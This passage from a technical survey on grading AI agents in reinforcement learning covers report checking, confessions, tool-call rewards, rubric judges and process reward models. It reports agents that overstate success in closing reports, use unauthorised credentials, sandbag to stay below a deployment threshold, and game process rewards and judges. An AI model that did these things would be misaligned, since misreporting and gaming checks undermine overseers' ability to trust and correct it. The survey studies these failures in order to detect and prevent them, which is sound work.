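A grader that compares each run with an approved sequence of steps could reject the database fix. Graders of the end state can also reject valid work, as the overly specific tests in *SWE-sweep* show. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose designers had overlooked a legitimate alternative, so the database check penalised an agent for taking it. Careful screening seems to reduce such errors. METR's maintainers reviewed test-failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

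The objection to path checks is much weaker when the grader only enforces limits on what the agent may do. *NFTBench* includes 366 altered solutions that take a different but permitted route, and full-trajectory grading accepted all of them. For the payment task, a developer could keep the hidden tests and add a rule against using unauthorised credentials, which would catch C and leave the agent free to choose its own fix.

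Such rules still take work to write, and some are hard to turn into code. *BABA-Bench* leaves 134 rules of conduct out of its grade because applying them requires judgement. Some developers use a written rubric to grade the quality of the work process, but this method falls under grading intermediate steps.

### Checking the closing report against the log

An agent can reach a correct end state and still give a false account of how it got there. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

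Separately, they classified 339 claims from cases in which a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the error. Overstated success was the most common problem, at 69%. In one session, an agent reported that its change would create missing database tables before other code needed them. The agent had made the change, but the routine discarded every instruction it should have run, and the user saw the same errors after restarting the server.

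If the run has also failed its tests, final-state grading gives it a low score regardless of the report. Many false reports come from such runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failed airline and retail runs on τ²-Bench. The rate was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and check the result, though other differences between the tasks may contribute to the gap. But GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every run fails, and it can reinforce a false claim in a run that succeeds, as in behaviour E.

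A grader for the report must compare each claim with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that picks out the checkable claims, finds the relevant records and returns a verdict with its evidence. The records must be about the version of the work that the claim describes. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A grader that looked only for any successful run in the log would accept that claim.

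On 419 reports, the detector scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

Other models have accepted claims too readily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims against logs and then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 66 of these, but they found support for only 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Advani tested whether five judges could recognise false claims of success and found that confident closing language misled them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on τ²-Bench, even with the full task specification.

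Simple classifiers based on word patterns did better, scoring 0.83 on unseen tasks. Advani recommends them for flagging runs that need review. Using them as a training reward would be risky, because a model could learn to change its wording without becoming more honest.

Fixed rules are another option when the developer can specify what evidence a claim needs. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores an agent's answer and its search for evidence separately. The developer specifies which sources the agent must check, which it may not use and what period the question covers, but not the order of the steps. For a claim that something did not happen, the search counts for 70% of the combined score and the answer for 30%. Using forbidden sources lowers the combined score.

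In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether someone had created a certain page on a company's internal site. It answered that the page did not exist, but it had never opened the document that would have proved it wrong. Two other models, which read only the question and the answer, gave it 0.85 and 0.90. *GroundEval* gave the answer 0 for correctness and the search 0.27, for a combined score of 0.19.

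The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two judges, who had neither the log nor the correct answer. An ordinary answer key would also have caught this error. *GroundEval* is more useful when an agent gives the right answer without proper evidence, for example by correctly stating that a page does not exist after searching only one of the places it might be. Flynt tested a single agent model on 96 questions about a simulated company, so the results don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

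A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Across thousands of real coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the final report mentioned only about one action in eleven. Most omissions are harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But the report in behaviour C could pass a grader that checks each claim, because it could contain only true statements and never mention the unauthorised credentials. To catch the omission, the developer has to specify what every report must disclose.

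### Rewarding an honest confession separately

A developer can also train the model to report its own violations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second report, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. The developer uses that score to train only the confession, so it doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

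OpenAI rewards the answer and the confession separately so that the model never loses reward by admitting a fault. Suppose that a cheating answer earns 1 point, an honest confession earns 1 point, and a lie fools the confession grader half of the time. If the developer took back the answer's point after an admission, cheating and confessing would earn 1 point, while cheating and lying would earn 1.5 on average. With separate rewards, cheating and confessing earns 2 points, while cheating and lying still averages 1.5.

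The confession grader can be imperfect, as long as honesty remains the easier way to satisfy it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling its grader. Cheating maximises the reward for the answer, but in the confession the model can show exactly how it cheated. Even if a lie in the confession would succeed half the time, honesty earns more reward on average whenever the grader confirms true confessions more than half the time.

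OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge for both rewards. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge graded the answers less accurately, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied.

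OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 22% of cases, for example, it would have left one violation in five unconfessed.

In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, except in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In that test, a rule barred the model from deployment if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit.

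Confessions do not remove the reward for cheating, so training can still reinforce it. Developers can use confessions to find tests or instructions that need repair. If they instead used them to lower the reward for the answer, the model would again have a reason to hide its faults. The closing report that the user reads still needs checking, because OpenAI found that a model may hide misbehaviour in its main answer and then admit to it in a confession.

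A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* doubts that confessions will keep working as models improve. A true admission points the grader to a specific fault, but a false claim that everything is fine can be as hard to check as the answer itself. If a model can predict which false claims will pass, honesty may no longer be the easier way to earn the reward. OpenAI's weak-judge experiment supports confessions for faults that the grader can confirm once the model points them out, such as a wrong word count. It gives much less evidence about faults that a grader could not recognise even with help.

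## Grading tool calls and other intermediate steps

A process reward scores the steps an agent takes on the way to its result. It can distinguish a careful success from a careless one, which an outcome reward can't do. It can also rank failed runs against one another, so a group in which every run fails still provides a training signal. But the agent may learn to take steps that score well whether or not they help.

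Developers have four main ways to compute such a score. Fixed rules need the least judgement. Comparing the agent's calls with a reference list requires someone to decide in advance what a good run looks like. A written rubric leaves more judgement to the model that applies it, and a learned process reward model scores each step without written criteria.

### Fixed rules

A rule is a short program that examines the log. For the payment task, a developer might require that:

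- every tool call is valid JSON and names a tool that exists
- no call uses credentials other than those supplied for testing
- the log contains a failing test of the double charge before the first edit to the payment code

The credentials rule would catch behaviour C if the log records every credential the agent uses. The failing-test rule would catch B, which skips the reproduction. None of the three rules would catch D, which makes all the required calls without producing a working patch, or the false claim in E's closing report.

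Some systems reward the agent for following rules. In *SEARL* (2026), an agent that builds its own tools earns a positive reward for each step in the required format and for each tool call that runs successfully. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives about 0.33 to a call with the right tool name but the wrong parameters, and about 0.66 to a well-formed call that fails when it runs. This partial credit helps early in training, when few calls are fully correct.

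But a valid call may be useless. For example, a command that lists an irrelevant folder runs without error and would get full marks for validity. In pilot runs for *Synthesize and Reward*, the validity score levelled off well before the model reliably chose the right tools.

An agent can also take steps that only look like gathering evidence. In an example from *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent required to keep fixing and retrying after a failure could rerun the same test command several times and mislead the model that checks the requirement. The paper addresses this with programmed checks for such behavior, including repeated calls and commands that do nothing. A step scores −1 if it fails any of these checks and 0 otherwise.

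Rule-abiding steps earn nothing, so the agent can't raise its score by adding more of them. However, an agent that makes no calls also gets a perfect 0, so the developer needs another reward for doing the task. The checks also cover only the habits the developer thought of. For example, an agent might get around a repetition check by changing an irrelevant option each time it reruns the test.

### Matching calls to a reference list

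A reference list contains the calls a good run should make, usually with their arguments. The grader counts how many of the agent's calls match the list.

Recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that are on the list. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (agent's calls + reference calls)

Suppose the list of expected calls has 3 entries and the agent makes 16 different calls, including those 3. Its recall is perfect, but its F1 is 6 ÷ 19, or about 0.32. A grader that rewards only recall would therefore give a perfect score to an agent that calls everything.

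*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested this on chemistry questions with Qwen-2.5-7B, which could make up to 16 calls per question. When the reward was recall alone, the model did learn to call everything, and its F1 for tool choice was 32.82 out of 100. Adding precision to the reward raised F1 to 95.38, and the model then made about as many calls as the reference answers, which averaged 3.15 per question.

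Scoring the arguments as well can create less obvious loopholes. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses this reward, with a minimum of zero:

score = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × names + 0.5 × arguments − 0.1 × extra calls

"Names" is the share of reference calls that the agent matched by tool name. "Arguments" is the average share of correct arguments in only those matched calls. Suppose a customer-service agent should look up both an order and the refund policy. If it looks up the order perfectly and skips the policy, it scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.85. If it also looks up the policy but gets all the arguments wrong in that call, it scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that is unsure how to look up the policy may therefore score higher by skipping it.

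The same paper's code includes an all-or-nothing alternative, which gives a reward of 1 only if every call is exactly right. That removes the incentive to skip a call, but an agent that rarely gets every call right will rarely receive a reward.

*MATCH* (2026) points out that adding up scores for separate parts of a call can also give credit for arguments when the tool is wrong. For example, a call that cancels order 1234 has the same argument as a call that looks it up. *MATCH* therefore counts the arguments only if the tool name is correct.

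Even a well-designed matching score can penalise the database fix described earlier and give D full marks.

### A clinical procedure as the reference

Reference matching works best where a profession has already agreed on the steps. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) studies one such task, judging how strong the evidence is that a gene causes a disease. Experts follow a standard procedure from ClinGen, a clinical genetics resource, and choose one of five labels, from "No Known Disease Relationship" to "Definitive".

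In the experiment, a supervisor agent reads the abstracts of relevant papers. It then calls specialised sub-agents, each of which searches one paper for one kind of experimental evidence. The experts' records show which calls it should have made. A call matches only if both the sub-agent and the arguments are correct, and the process reward is

8 × F1³ − 4 − 0.5 × number of malformed calls

with limits of −4 and 4. Cubing the F1 score means that a mediocre set of calls earns little. With no malformed calls, an F1 of 0.5 gives −3, an F1 of 0.8 gives about 0.1 and a perfect match gives 4. The outcome reward is also 4 for the correct label, and it falls by 2 for each rank by which the label is wrong. Hybrid training gives the two rewards equal weight.

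These are the results with Qwen3-4B as the supervisor:

| Training | Correct label | F1 of calls | Exactly the right calls | F1 of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 0.504 | 10.5% | 0.417 |
| Outcome only | 73.2% | 0.479 | 8.2% | 0.392 |
| Process and outcome | 73.2% | 0.588 | 45.5% | 0.520 |

Outcome-only training nearly quadrupled the share of correct labels while the supervisor's calls got slightly worse, a decline that checking only the labels would have missed. Adding the process reward improved the calls without lowering accuracy. It also improved the evidence that the sub-agents found, although the reward scored only the supervisor's calls.

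Lee and colleagues ran the comparison with three model sizes, each with and without sub-agents. Hybrid training gave more correct labels than outcome-only training in four of the six cases and the same number in one. In the remaining case, the smallest model with sub-agents, accuracy was 75.0% with hybrid training and 78.6% with outcome-only training.

The task was simpler than most agent work in two ways. The supervisor made all its calls in a single batch, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward helps an agent choose its next step based on the last result. During training, the supervisor also received the experts' findings instead of the sub-agents' output, so it wasn't trained to handle bad tool results.

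### Rubrics that a model applies

Some qualities of good work are hard to check with a program, such as whether an agent's test really reproduces the bug. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, trained a coding agent with a rubric for such qualities. A language model reads the trajectory, scores it from 0 to 1 on seven points and takes a weighted average:

| Quality | What the judge looks for | Weight |
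|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | A small patch that addresses the root cause, in files the agent has read | 0.15 |
| Test relevance | Tests that show the bug before the fix and check the behaviour again afterwards | 0.18 |
| Coverage | Edge cases as well as the main case | 0.12 |
| Rigour | Precise checks, not scripts that just print "passed" | 0.15 |
| Discrimination | Tests that a wrong patch would fail | 0.14 |
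| Regression guard | Use of existing tests to confirm that nothing else broke | 0.12 |
| Integrity | Tests that really ran, and failures that the agent acted on | 0.14 |

Six of the seven points, with 85% of the weight, concern how the agent checked its own work. The judge can see the official tests and the accepted patch, but is instructed to use them only to assess the agent's tests. It must not penalise a fix that differs from the accepted patch. It also shouldn't lower a score just because the log contains error messages, since normal exploration produces many harmless ones. It should penalise the agent for ignoring a failure.

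This rubric should give A a much higher score than B. But it has no item for permissions, so C could get full marks. The weighted average also lets strengths make up for a serious fault. An agent that ignored a failing test and submitted its patch anyway would get 0 for integrity, but could still score 0.86 overall. The log that the judge reads also omits the middle of long tool outputs to save space, so the judge can't assess that part.

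The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Outcome rewards raised this to 69.1%, and the rubric reward raised it to 69.7%. The difference between the two rewards is only about three tasks in 500, which is weak evidence that the rubric produces a better agent. The average rubric score climbed to 0.76 during training, which suggests that the agent checked its work more carefully. But the score came from the judge the agent was training to satisfy, so an independent review would be more convincing.

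A process score may add little on successful runs if they already meet every criterion. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) therefore uses its process score only to rank failed runs.

### Assigning rubric verdicts to steps

Peng and colleagues reduce the rubric to one score for the whole run. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also traces each verdict back to the steps behind it. It uses no outcome reward, because many tasks have no reliable test of success.

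For each task, a judge writes criteria based on the instructions and on the agent's attempts. It marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable for every run, and cites the steps that decided the verdict. After dropping the criteria that no run failed, *DRACO* scores each run as

(passes − fails) ÷ (passes + fails)

Standard GRPO turns these scores into an advantage for each run. *DRACO* then divides the run's advantage among its steps. A step's quality, Q, is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. Each step receives credit in proportion to Q if the run's advantage is positive, or blame in proportion to 1 − Q if it is negative.

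Suppose a run has three steps of equal length:

| Step quality | Step's advantage if the run's is +1 | Step's advantage if the run's is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

The average is still +1 or −1, so the run has the same total influence on training as before. Making a step longer doesn't increase its total influence, because its share is spread over more tokens.

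This could prevent one of the customer-service accidents described earlier, in which an agent retrieved the right order and policy but gave the wrong answer about a refund. If the judge cites the steps correctly, the method will penalize the answer and not the tool calls. It does less for the opposite accident, in which a wrong lookup leads to a correct answer, because *DRACO* gives a bad step in a good run no credit but never a negative advantage.

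Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. These are the success rates on 168 new tasks:

| Training reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69.4% |
| Random | 74.0% |
| Outcome, from unit tests | 80.0% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% |
| Task-specific rubrics | 82.1% |
| Task-specific rubrics with step credit | 85.3% |

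Step credit helped most when the criteria were specific to the task. A general criterion such as "uses tools efficiently" gives the judge little reason to cite one step over another. The fixed rubric also stopped being informative early, because the agent was passing about 95% of its criteria within 25 training steps.

The advantage over outcome rewards was smaller on a harder set with unfamiliar apps (61.5% against 59.9%). Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. They also point out that a higher success rate doesn't prove that the credit reached the right steps. The gain from random rewards shows that some improvement can occur even when the reward contains no information.

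Rubric scores depend heavily on the judge. When Gandhi and colleagues had the trained model regrade criteria that GPT-5.4 had already graded, it passed 30.4% of those GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. A judge that errs mostly by passing criteria it should fail rewards the agent for work it hasn't done.

The "not applicable" verdict creates another possible gap. A run with six passes and two fails scores 0.5. If the agent skipped the part of the task that caused both fails, and the judge marked those criteria as not applicable, the score would rise to 1. A criterion requiring the agent to attempt every part of the task would help close this gap.

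### Learned process reward models

A process reward model learns from training data instead of written rules or criteria. In mathematics, people can label each line of reasoning as right or wrong. An agent's actions are harder to label. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) explain in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button, and that it may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. The usual solution is to predict, after each step, how likely the agent is to succeed.

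Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a process reward model on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent plays many games, and each action in each situation gets a target based on the average result of the games that included it. For example, if the agent opened a certain drawer in ten games and won seven of them, the target would be about 0.7. The model learns to predict these targets, and the agent trains to choose actions that the model scores highly. The cycle then repeats with new games. After three cycles, a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate had risen from 64.9% to 88.1%.

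But the agent could also learn to exploit the process reward model. In one experiment, Choudhury trained the reward model on 10,000 games. After 400 training steps, the agent's actual success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the process score kept rising. As a possible way to detect the problem, Choudhury also trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores went up.

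One suspected cause of the reward hacking was too little data. Choudhury set out to compare 10,000 games with 70,000, but the paper shows curves of process score and success only for the smaller set. For 70,000 games, it reports only that two ways of training the process reward model performed about equally well, so it is unclear whether more data would have prevented the hacking.

More data did seem to help in a different experiment. With only 10,000 games, the agent's success rate fell from about 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then blended the targets with scores from 70,000 games played by a reference policy, an existing agent that succeeded 65% of the time. This time the success rate rose steadily to 82%. Blending changed what the process reward model learned as well as the amount of data, so the data alone may not explain the improvement.

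Xi and colleagues trained their model, AgentPRM (not to be confused with Choudhury's system of the same name), to predict both promise and progress. Promise is the chance of eventual success after a step, and progress is how much that chance has changed since the previous step. If a step raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7, its promise is 0.7 and its progress is +0.3. The training loss is the error in predicting promise plus the error in predicting progress multiplied by a chosen weight.

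Xi and colleagues used AgentPRM to guide a search in which the agent proposes several actions at each step and keeps those with the highest scores. When they widened the search in two stages on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent's result improved from 61.0 to 72.5 and then to 76.0. With a model that scored only promise, it rose from 50.5 to 59.0, then fell to 54.5.

AgentPRM was therefore more stable as the search grew, but the agent's weights didn't change during the search. That makes it an easier test than Choudhury's, in which the agent trained against the process score for hundreds of steps and had time to learn the score's weaknesses.

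A developer who doubts a learned score can limit its use to choosing between finished attempts. Peng and colleagues trained a small model on runs left over from earlier experiments and used it to pick the best of six attempts at each task, which raised their coding agent's success rate from 69.7% to 73.0%. The agent can't learn to exploit the score because the score plays no part in its training. Selection can still favour attempts that the scoring model overrates, which may be why the promise-only model did worse in the widest search.

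### Rewarding progress without paying for extra steps

After scoring the steps, the developer has to turn the scores into a reward. Simply adding them up can pay the agent for needless work. Suppose an agent gets 1 for fixing the payment bug and 0.05 for every valid tool call:

| Run | Reward for the fix | Bonus for valid calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug in 10 calls | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
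| Fixes the bug in 10 calls, then makes 20 needless ones | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Makes 40 valid calls and fixes nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The run that fixes nothing scores higher than the efficient one. With a smaller bonus, the agent would just need more unnecessary calls to reach the same total.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to reward progress without this problem. Their method is called potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for how close the agent is to finishing. A step from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

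γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor, usually just below or equal to 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In a run of three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel out, however many steps the run has. If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every run that starts from the same state, so the bonuses can't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

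In the payment task, the potential might be 0 at the start, 1 once the agent has found the cause, 2 once it has written a patch, and 0 again when the run ends. With γ equal to 1, finding the cause and writing the patch each earn +1, and submitting the patch earns −2. An agent that deletes its patch and rewrites it loses 1 and then gains 1, so repeating the work earns nothing extra. If these bonuses replaced the reward for valid calls, the three runs in the table would earn 1, 1 and 0.

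The guarantee depends on the potential dropping to zero at the end of the run. If a run could end with a potential of 2 just because it contained a patch, the agent would get a reward even for a patch that doesn't work.

Potential-based shaping also has no effect under basic GRPO if the developer adds the bonuses to a single score for the whole run. Every run in the group gets the same extra amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean score. The bonuses can help only if training assigns credit to each step separately. Even then, they only provide earlier feedback about the original goal.

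The blended score in Choudhury's second experiment contains a term of this form, with the reference policy's expected success as the potential. But Choudhury mixes the term with another score at equal weight instead of adding it to the reward, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't apply. If the term had full weight, the method would amount to imitation learning.

*TACO* (2026) values a single tool call with a simpler difference, the probe score after the call minus the score before it, so a misleading result counts against the call. *TACO* found this difference harder to exploit than the probe score alone. One likely reason is that the effect of a trick that raises both scores cancels out.

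### Sum, minimum or product

Shaping uses estimates of how close the agent is to its goal, but a step score can also be the probability that the step is correct. Summing these probabilities is misleading for a long run. If an agent takes 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being correct, the sum is 99 out of 100. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

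The minimum and the product avoid this in different ways:

| Run | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 99 steps at 1 and one at 0.10 | 99.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 steps at 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The sum gives the highest score to the run with one step that is almost certainly wrong. The minimum picks out that step but ignores the many small risks in the other long run. The product accounts for both, but it depends on accurate probabilities. If a grader gave each of the 100 steps 0.97 instead of 0.99, the product would fall from 0.37 to about 0.05.

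Both the minimum and the product tend to favour short runs, since an extra step can lower the score but never raise it. They also treat every mistake as permanent, even though an agent can often undo a wrong click or a bad edit. Multiplying makes no sense for scores that already predict the result of the whole run, such as Choudhury's or Xi and colleagues'. Xi and colleagues rank complete runs by the score of the final step alone.

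Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used a process reward model to score each step and compared the sum and the minimum of those scores in training. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum. The models solved mathematical problems without tools, so the results may not carry over fully to agents.

Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5. Summing gives each step its own score plus all the later ones, so the steps get 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, and training encourages the first two steps even though the solution goes wrong. PURE gives the worst score to every step up to and including the worst one, so all three get −0.5. Any later steps would get 0.

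Training with sums collapsed at step 25. The process reward model tended to give high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to incorrect working, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 to about 30.

With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and average accuracy reached 49.3. Training on the correctness of the final answer gave a similar average, 48.3, but took about three times as long to reach the same accuracy.

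Even so, the model eventually learned another exploit, which was to reply with irrelevant text such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. At training step 270, process scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without information about whether another follows. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that used only the process reward model.

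In one version, the way training compared runs also penalised solutions with more steps, even when their total process scores were equal. The model responded by writing its whole solution as a single step, which left no separate steps to grade.

Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse at step 270 and raised the average to 53.3. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in another run with the same mix, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long and highly repetitive solutions had begun to pass the answer check. The check did not account for repetition, and the process reward model's training data had included no examples of it.

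## Grading the written reasoning

In the payment task, the agent's chain of thought may contain information that no other segment shows, such as why the agent suspects a retry after a timeout, or a plan to fit the patch to the visible tests. The developer has to decide whether this text should affect the reward. They could grade it for correctness, so that a sound diagnosis scores better than a confused one, or for good intentions, marking down any run whose reasoning includes a plan to cheat. They could also leave it ungraded and read it as evidence of what the agent was doing.

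Most of the evidence in favour of grading comes from mathematics, where a grader can check each step against the problem.

### Right answers from wrong working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports two error rates for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correct answers for which human raters found at least one wrong step in the working.

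One version of the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Another saw only five worked examples, in its prompt. It made 96 attempts at each problem, trained on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. At test time, each version made 96 attempts again. Either a majority vote or a reward model, trained to predict whether an attempt would end in the right answer, then chose among them:

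| Training | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two versions' final answers were about equally accurate, but the version trained on answers made more mistakes in its working. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice per outing, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12, but wrote in its working that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

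The trace errors are rough estimates. Depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step, the 19.8% could be from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the 11.4% from 4.8% to 18.0%. Answers took much less work to supply, at one to four tokens per problem compared with hundreds for a worked solution. If only the answer matters, the extra work added little.

The reward model was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched people's judgements of individual steps more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the second version against this reward model instead of the answer check, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

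They warn that this may not carry over to other fields. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that predicts success learns to detect bad steps. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can help an agent succeed. For example, an agent that fits its patch to the visible tests is more likely to pass them, so a reward model trained on test results could learn to favour that behaviour.

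### 800,000 labelled steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more human feedback. People marked each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. The final dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

Most of the solutions shown to the labellers had a high score from the current process reward model but a wrong final answer, so each of these contained at least one mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

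Lightman and colleagues tested the finished reward model by having it choose the best of many solutions to each problem. It scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

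That comparison is unfair because the two reward models had different training data. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels still gave better results than final-answer checks, partly because answer checks give full credit to solutions that are right by luck. When the large model judged each solution as a whole, which let it reject lucky ones, the results were better than with answer checks but still worse than with step labels. The remaining advantage of step labels presumably came from showing where each solution first went wrong.

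The experiment didn't train any model against these scores, so it doesn't show how that training would change a model's reasoning. The collapses in the previous section show that a process score can be good at choosing between solutions and still be unsafe as a training reward.

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI also presented step grading as a safety measure, and argued that it directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. Safer methods often reduce performance, but step grading improved it, at least in mathematics. OpenAI now has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. The steps graded in the 2023 work were the solution itself, whereas reasoning models write a separate chain of thought before they answer, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour.

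### Does it still help when a program can check the answer?

Many developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1 learned from two rewards, one for the right answer and one for the right format. Nothing scored its reasoning, yet it learned to check its own work. Rewarding right answers also favours sound reasoning whenever that reasoning makes a right answer more likely.

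Lucky answers are still common. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts review various models' answers to 2,500 science and engineering questions. About 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. In one example, the task is to find the area of a circle of radius 2. The response uses the circumference formula, 2πr, and gets 4π, which happens to equal the area.

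They then trained two models with a reward that required both a correct answer and a sound derivation, and compared them with models rewarded for the answer alone. GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses in both cases. With the stricter reward, average accuracy across seven tests rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved on six of the tests, but its accuracy on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level questions in many fields, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

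The judge gave the correct verdict on only 46% of lucky answers in the *PRIME* benchmark. That figure understates its ability on ordinary responses, because the benchmark includes only responses on which this same judge had given inconsistent verdicts. Still, a grader that misses many flawed derivations can apparently improve training if the answer check remains in place.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that jump to the right answer without deriving it. They suspected the model sometimes remembered the answer from its earlier training. To test this, they asked for the answer with no working and examined the model's 64 most likely replies. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws in the reasoning.

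They then trained a model with a reward that scored the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem. The jumps became 71% less common. They also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. This rate was 26.7% with answer-only training and 62.6% with the rubric. When only the answer had to be correct, the rates were 57.9% and 83.9%. The rubric therefore narrowed the gap between right answers and sound solutions from about 31 points to 21.

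Scoring steps without the answer can make the reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and checked the logic of the reasoning on 45:

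| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 25 of 45 |
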